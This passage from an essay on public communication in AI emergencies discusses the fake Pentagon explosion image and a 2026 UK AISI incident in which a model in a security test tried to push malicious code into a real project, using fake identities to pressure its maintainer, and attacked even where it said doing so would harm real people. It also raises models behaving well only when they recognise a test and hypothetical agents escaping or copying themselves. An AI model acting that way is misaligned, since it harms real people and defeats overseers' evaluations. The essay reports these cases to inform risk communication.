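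### The fake Pentagon image

At about ten in the morning on 22 May 2023, an image of black smoke beside a building, apparently made with AI, began spreading quickly on Twitter as a photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon. Several of the accounts that shared it had paid for blue ticks, and one of these posed as Bloomberg News. At 10.27 the Pentagon's police and the fire department of Arlington County, where the Pentagon stands, jointly announced that there had been no explosion and that the public was in no danger.

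The fire department flatly denied the explosion with almost no explanation, and the denial needed little more. The department would know about an explosion in its own area, and people nearby could check for themselves. It is less clear how much the denial helped. Share prices dipped for a few minutes soon after ten but seem to have recovered before the department spoke, so traders had probably already stopped believing the image.

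### The British institute's disclosure

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had more to explain in 2026, because the harmful conduct happened in its own test. In late July, a model doing a security exercise tried to get malicious code into a real software project, using fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour.

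AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) appeared a week later, on 4 August. Before publishing it, staff informed the website hosting the software project and contacted other people affected. Staff had found no resulting real-world harm, but they called the behaviour new and serious. They reported that AI agents had acted out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs, and said they could not yet tell how likely this was elsewhere or whether the model had understood that it was dealing with real people. They admitted that they had deliberately allowed internet access and had no monitoring designed to catch such conduct in real time. They also advised organisations on precautions and planned an outside review.

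This explanation is close to ideal, though it included some reassurance. AISI said there was "no clear indication" of similar activity outside tests. That statement is only as reliable as the search behind it, and the institute was still checking its own past tests for incidents it might have missed.

On 23 October AISI (2026) published a further investigation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated repeats of the test, the model often concluded for invalid reasons that its targets were not real people. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. These findings partly settled a question AISI had left open in August. AISI had admitted its doubt then, so unlike British ministers on the safety of beef, it had nothing to retract.

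AISI drew criticism despite its openness. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that "you just don't test without monitoring". Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought AISI was right to disclose the incident. Both judged what AISI did, and neither accused it of hiding anything. No known poll measured whether the disclosure changed public trust, and most people probably never heard of it.

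AISI also had an easier task than officials would have in an emergency, because it had stopped the tests before it spoke. A week is a reasonable time to write up a contained incident but far too long to wait if the agents are still active.

### Why an AI emergency would be harder to explain

AISI could publish within a week partly because it had run the test and held the records. If a model misbehaved inside a company, the company would hold the records. In a September letter to the Senate, the American campaign group ARI (2026) and its allies complained that companies had not been fully transparent about incidents with unreleased models, and that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what those models could do. Hashim and colleagues report that the Super Intelligence Force has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Auditors could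 give officials a second source of evidence, provided their contracts let them talk to the government in a crisis.

Other evidence may be classified. An intelligence agency might detect an attack by methods it can't reveal, and officials would then be asking the public to trust them, as Clayton did over the NSA's failure. They could let a few senior opposition politicians see the evidence and say publicly whether they agreed with the conclusion. Huang's surveys in China on rebuttals by known critics give some reason to expect this to help.

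Experts also disagree about what the evidence means. Anthropic, the model's developer, published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day that AISI published its investigation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations agreed that this model was the most aggressive they had tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have been better at recognising a test. A worried citizen would want to know which explanation is right, because a model that behaves well only in tests is not safe.

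An official in that position could report that newer models from this developer attacked less often and that experts disagreed about why. Saying that newer models were safer would have been over-reassuring, because AISI had found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

Finally, people can use AI to fake both the threat and the official response. The Pentagon hoax used a fake picture of an explosion, but a forger could now add a convincing video of the fire chief confirming it. During a real attack, a fake all-clear might do more damage than a fake alarm. Because the public knows such fakes exist, officials could also dismiss genuine footage of their own failures as a deepfake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

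Governments could tell people in advance where to check whether a warning is real. An agency might promise to post every emergency statement on its website, have it read on local radio and give it to local emergency offices that people can call, so that a forger would have to fake all three. Using several channels would also help if an attack disabled the internet.

### When a warning is worth giving

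A warning prevents only some of the harm that an event would cause without one, because not everyone complies and complying does not always help. The first section's rule for issuing warnings assumed that a warning prevents all of it. Suppose officials see signs of an AI attack on electronic payments. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real, *L* the loss if nobody acts, *c* the share of that loss avoided because people comply, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Warning pays if

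*p* × *c* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *F*,

which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *c* × *L*).

With *L* = 100, *F* = 5 and *c* = 0.6, the threshold is 5/65, or about 8 per cent. If people trust officials less and *c* falls to 0.3, the threshold rises to 5/35, or about 14 per cent. Officials who put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent should therefore warn the public if *c* is 0.6, but not if it is 0.3.

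Lost trust also reduces the value of warnings that are still worth giving. At a 20 per cent chance of attack, a warning gains 12 and loses 4 when compliance (*c*) is 0.6, for a net gain of 8. When *c* is 0.3, the warning gains 6 and still loses 4, so halving compliance cuts the net gain by three-quarters, to 2.

Today's decision can also affect the next warning. Suppose officials will later face a similar threat with a 20 per cent chance of being real. If a false alarm today would lower *c* from 0.6 to 0.55 by then, the expected loss from that later threat would rise by 0.2 × 0.05 × 100 = 1. If a missed event today would lower *c* to 0.3, it would rise by 6. In total, the loss from a false alarm is 6 and a correct warning saves 66, so the threshold is 6/72, still about 8 per cent. The two effects on trust nearly cancel in this example, but with other numbers the threshold could move either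 way. Tornado research suggests that false alarms reduce compliance modestly, and nobody has measured how a missed AI attack would affect it.

The model leaves out the option of waiting. At a 10 per cent chance, warning immediately has a net gain of 1.5. If engineers could find out for certain within three hours, and the delay only lowered *c* from 0.6 to 0.5, waiting would gain 5, because officials would never raise a false alarm. If the attack were spreading so fast that the delay lowered *c* to 0.1, waiting would gain only 1, so officials should warn the public immediately.

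*F* also depends on what officials ask for. If the attack never comes, advising people to keep some cash at home does little harm, but closing the banks for a day does a lot. Officials could also start by warning only the banks. In the model, *p* is a known number, but experts may put the chance of an unprecedented event at anything from 1 to 50 per cent.

For the worst AI disasters, ordinary people might be able to do almost nothing to reduce the loss. If *c* were 0.02, the threshold would rise to 5/7, or about 71 per cent, so by this rule officials should keep quiet about a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. That would outrage most people. The model leaves out that they might want to be with their families or press the government to act, and that many would think they had a right to know.

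### Three draft statements

Suppose first that the threat is real and AI agents have escaped from a company's test. An official could say: "Since four this morning, escaped AI agents have been breaking into email accounts. We have confirmed break-ins at 40 organisations, and we think there is about a 1 in 4 chance that they will reach home accounts today. If you get an urgent request for money, even in a voice you know, ring the person back on a number you already had. We don't yet know how many agents are running. It makes sense to be frightened. We'll give another update at noon, here and on local radio."

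An imagined threat might be a fake video of an AI system shutting down a power station. Officials could say: "The video of Millbrook power station is fake. Engineers inside the station checked the controls at 10.15, and it is running normally. The live readings on the grid operator's website show the same thing. Anyone who watched that video had good reason to be alarmed. You don't need to do anything. We don't know who made it. We're talking only about this station this morning, and we'll tell you if anything changes." The last sentence avoids the mistake that officials made in L'Aquila when they went from rebutting a prediction to telling people they were safe.

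In the third case, which is unresolved, an official might say, "A company told us last night that an unreleased AI model may have copied itself onto outside computers. Its engineers think this probably didn't happen, but some of our testers think it may have. We put the chance at between 5 and 20 per cent. That is a judgement, because we have little experience of such cases. We've found no harm so far, but we have checked only a third of the records. The company has stopped running the model. We've asked banks and hospitals to check their systems, and we aren't asking you to do anything different today. We'll publish what we know on Friday, even if we still aren't sure."

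That range includes the 8 per cent threshold from the earlier example, so the rule gives no clear answer. The official therefore asks only for checks that would do little harm if the model never escaped.

The table marks which parts of the statements have support from experiments, none of which involved an AI emergency.

| Part of the statement | Used for | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| A probability together with an instruction | Real threat | Yes. LeClerc and Joslyn found better decisions and more trust in a road-salting game |
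| Specific evidence against a rumour | Imagined threat | Some. In Huang's surveys, detailed and conclusive rebuttals could restore trust |
| A range instead of one figure | Unresolved threat | Mixed. Batteux and colleagues found that trust fell less after an error, but in other experiments uncertainty lowered trust |
| Open admission of bad news | Real and unresolved threats | Some. Petersen and colleagues found more trust but less willingness to take a vaccine |
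| Telling people their worry is reasonable | Real and imagined threats | No direct test |
| How much of the evidence officials have checked | Unresolved threat | No known test |
| A time for the next update | Real and unresolved threats | No known test |

Researchers could test the sentences about worry cheaply in a survey experiment. They would also need to ask participants whether they would ring back before sending money, since a sentence might make people like the official more without protecting their savings.
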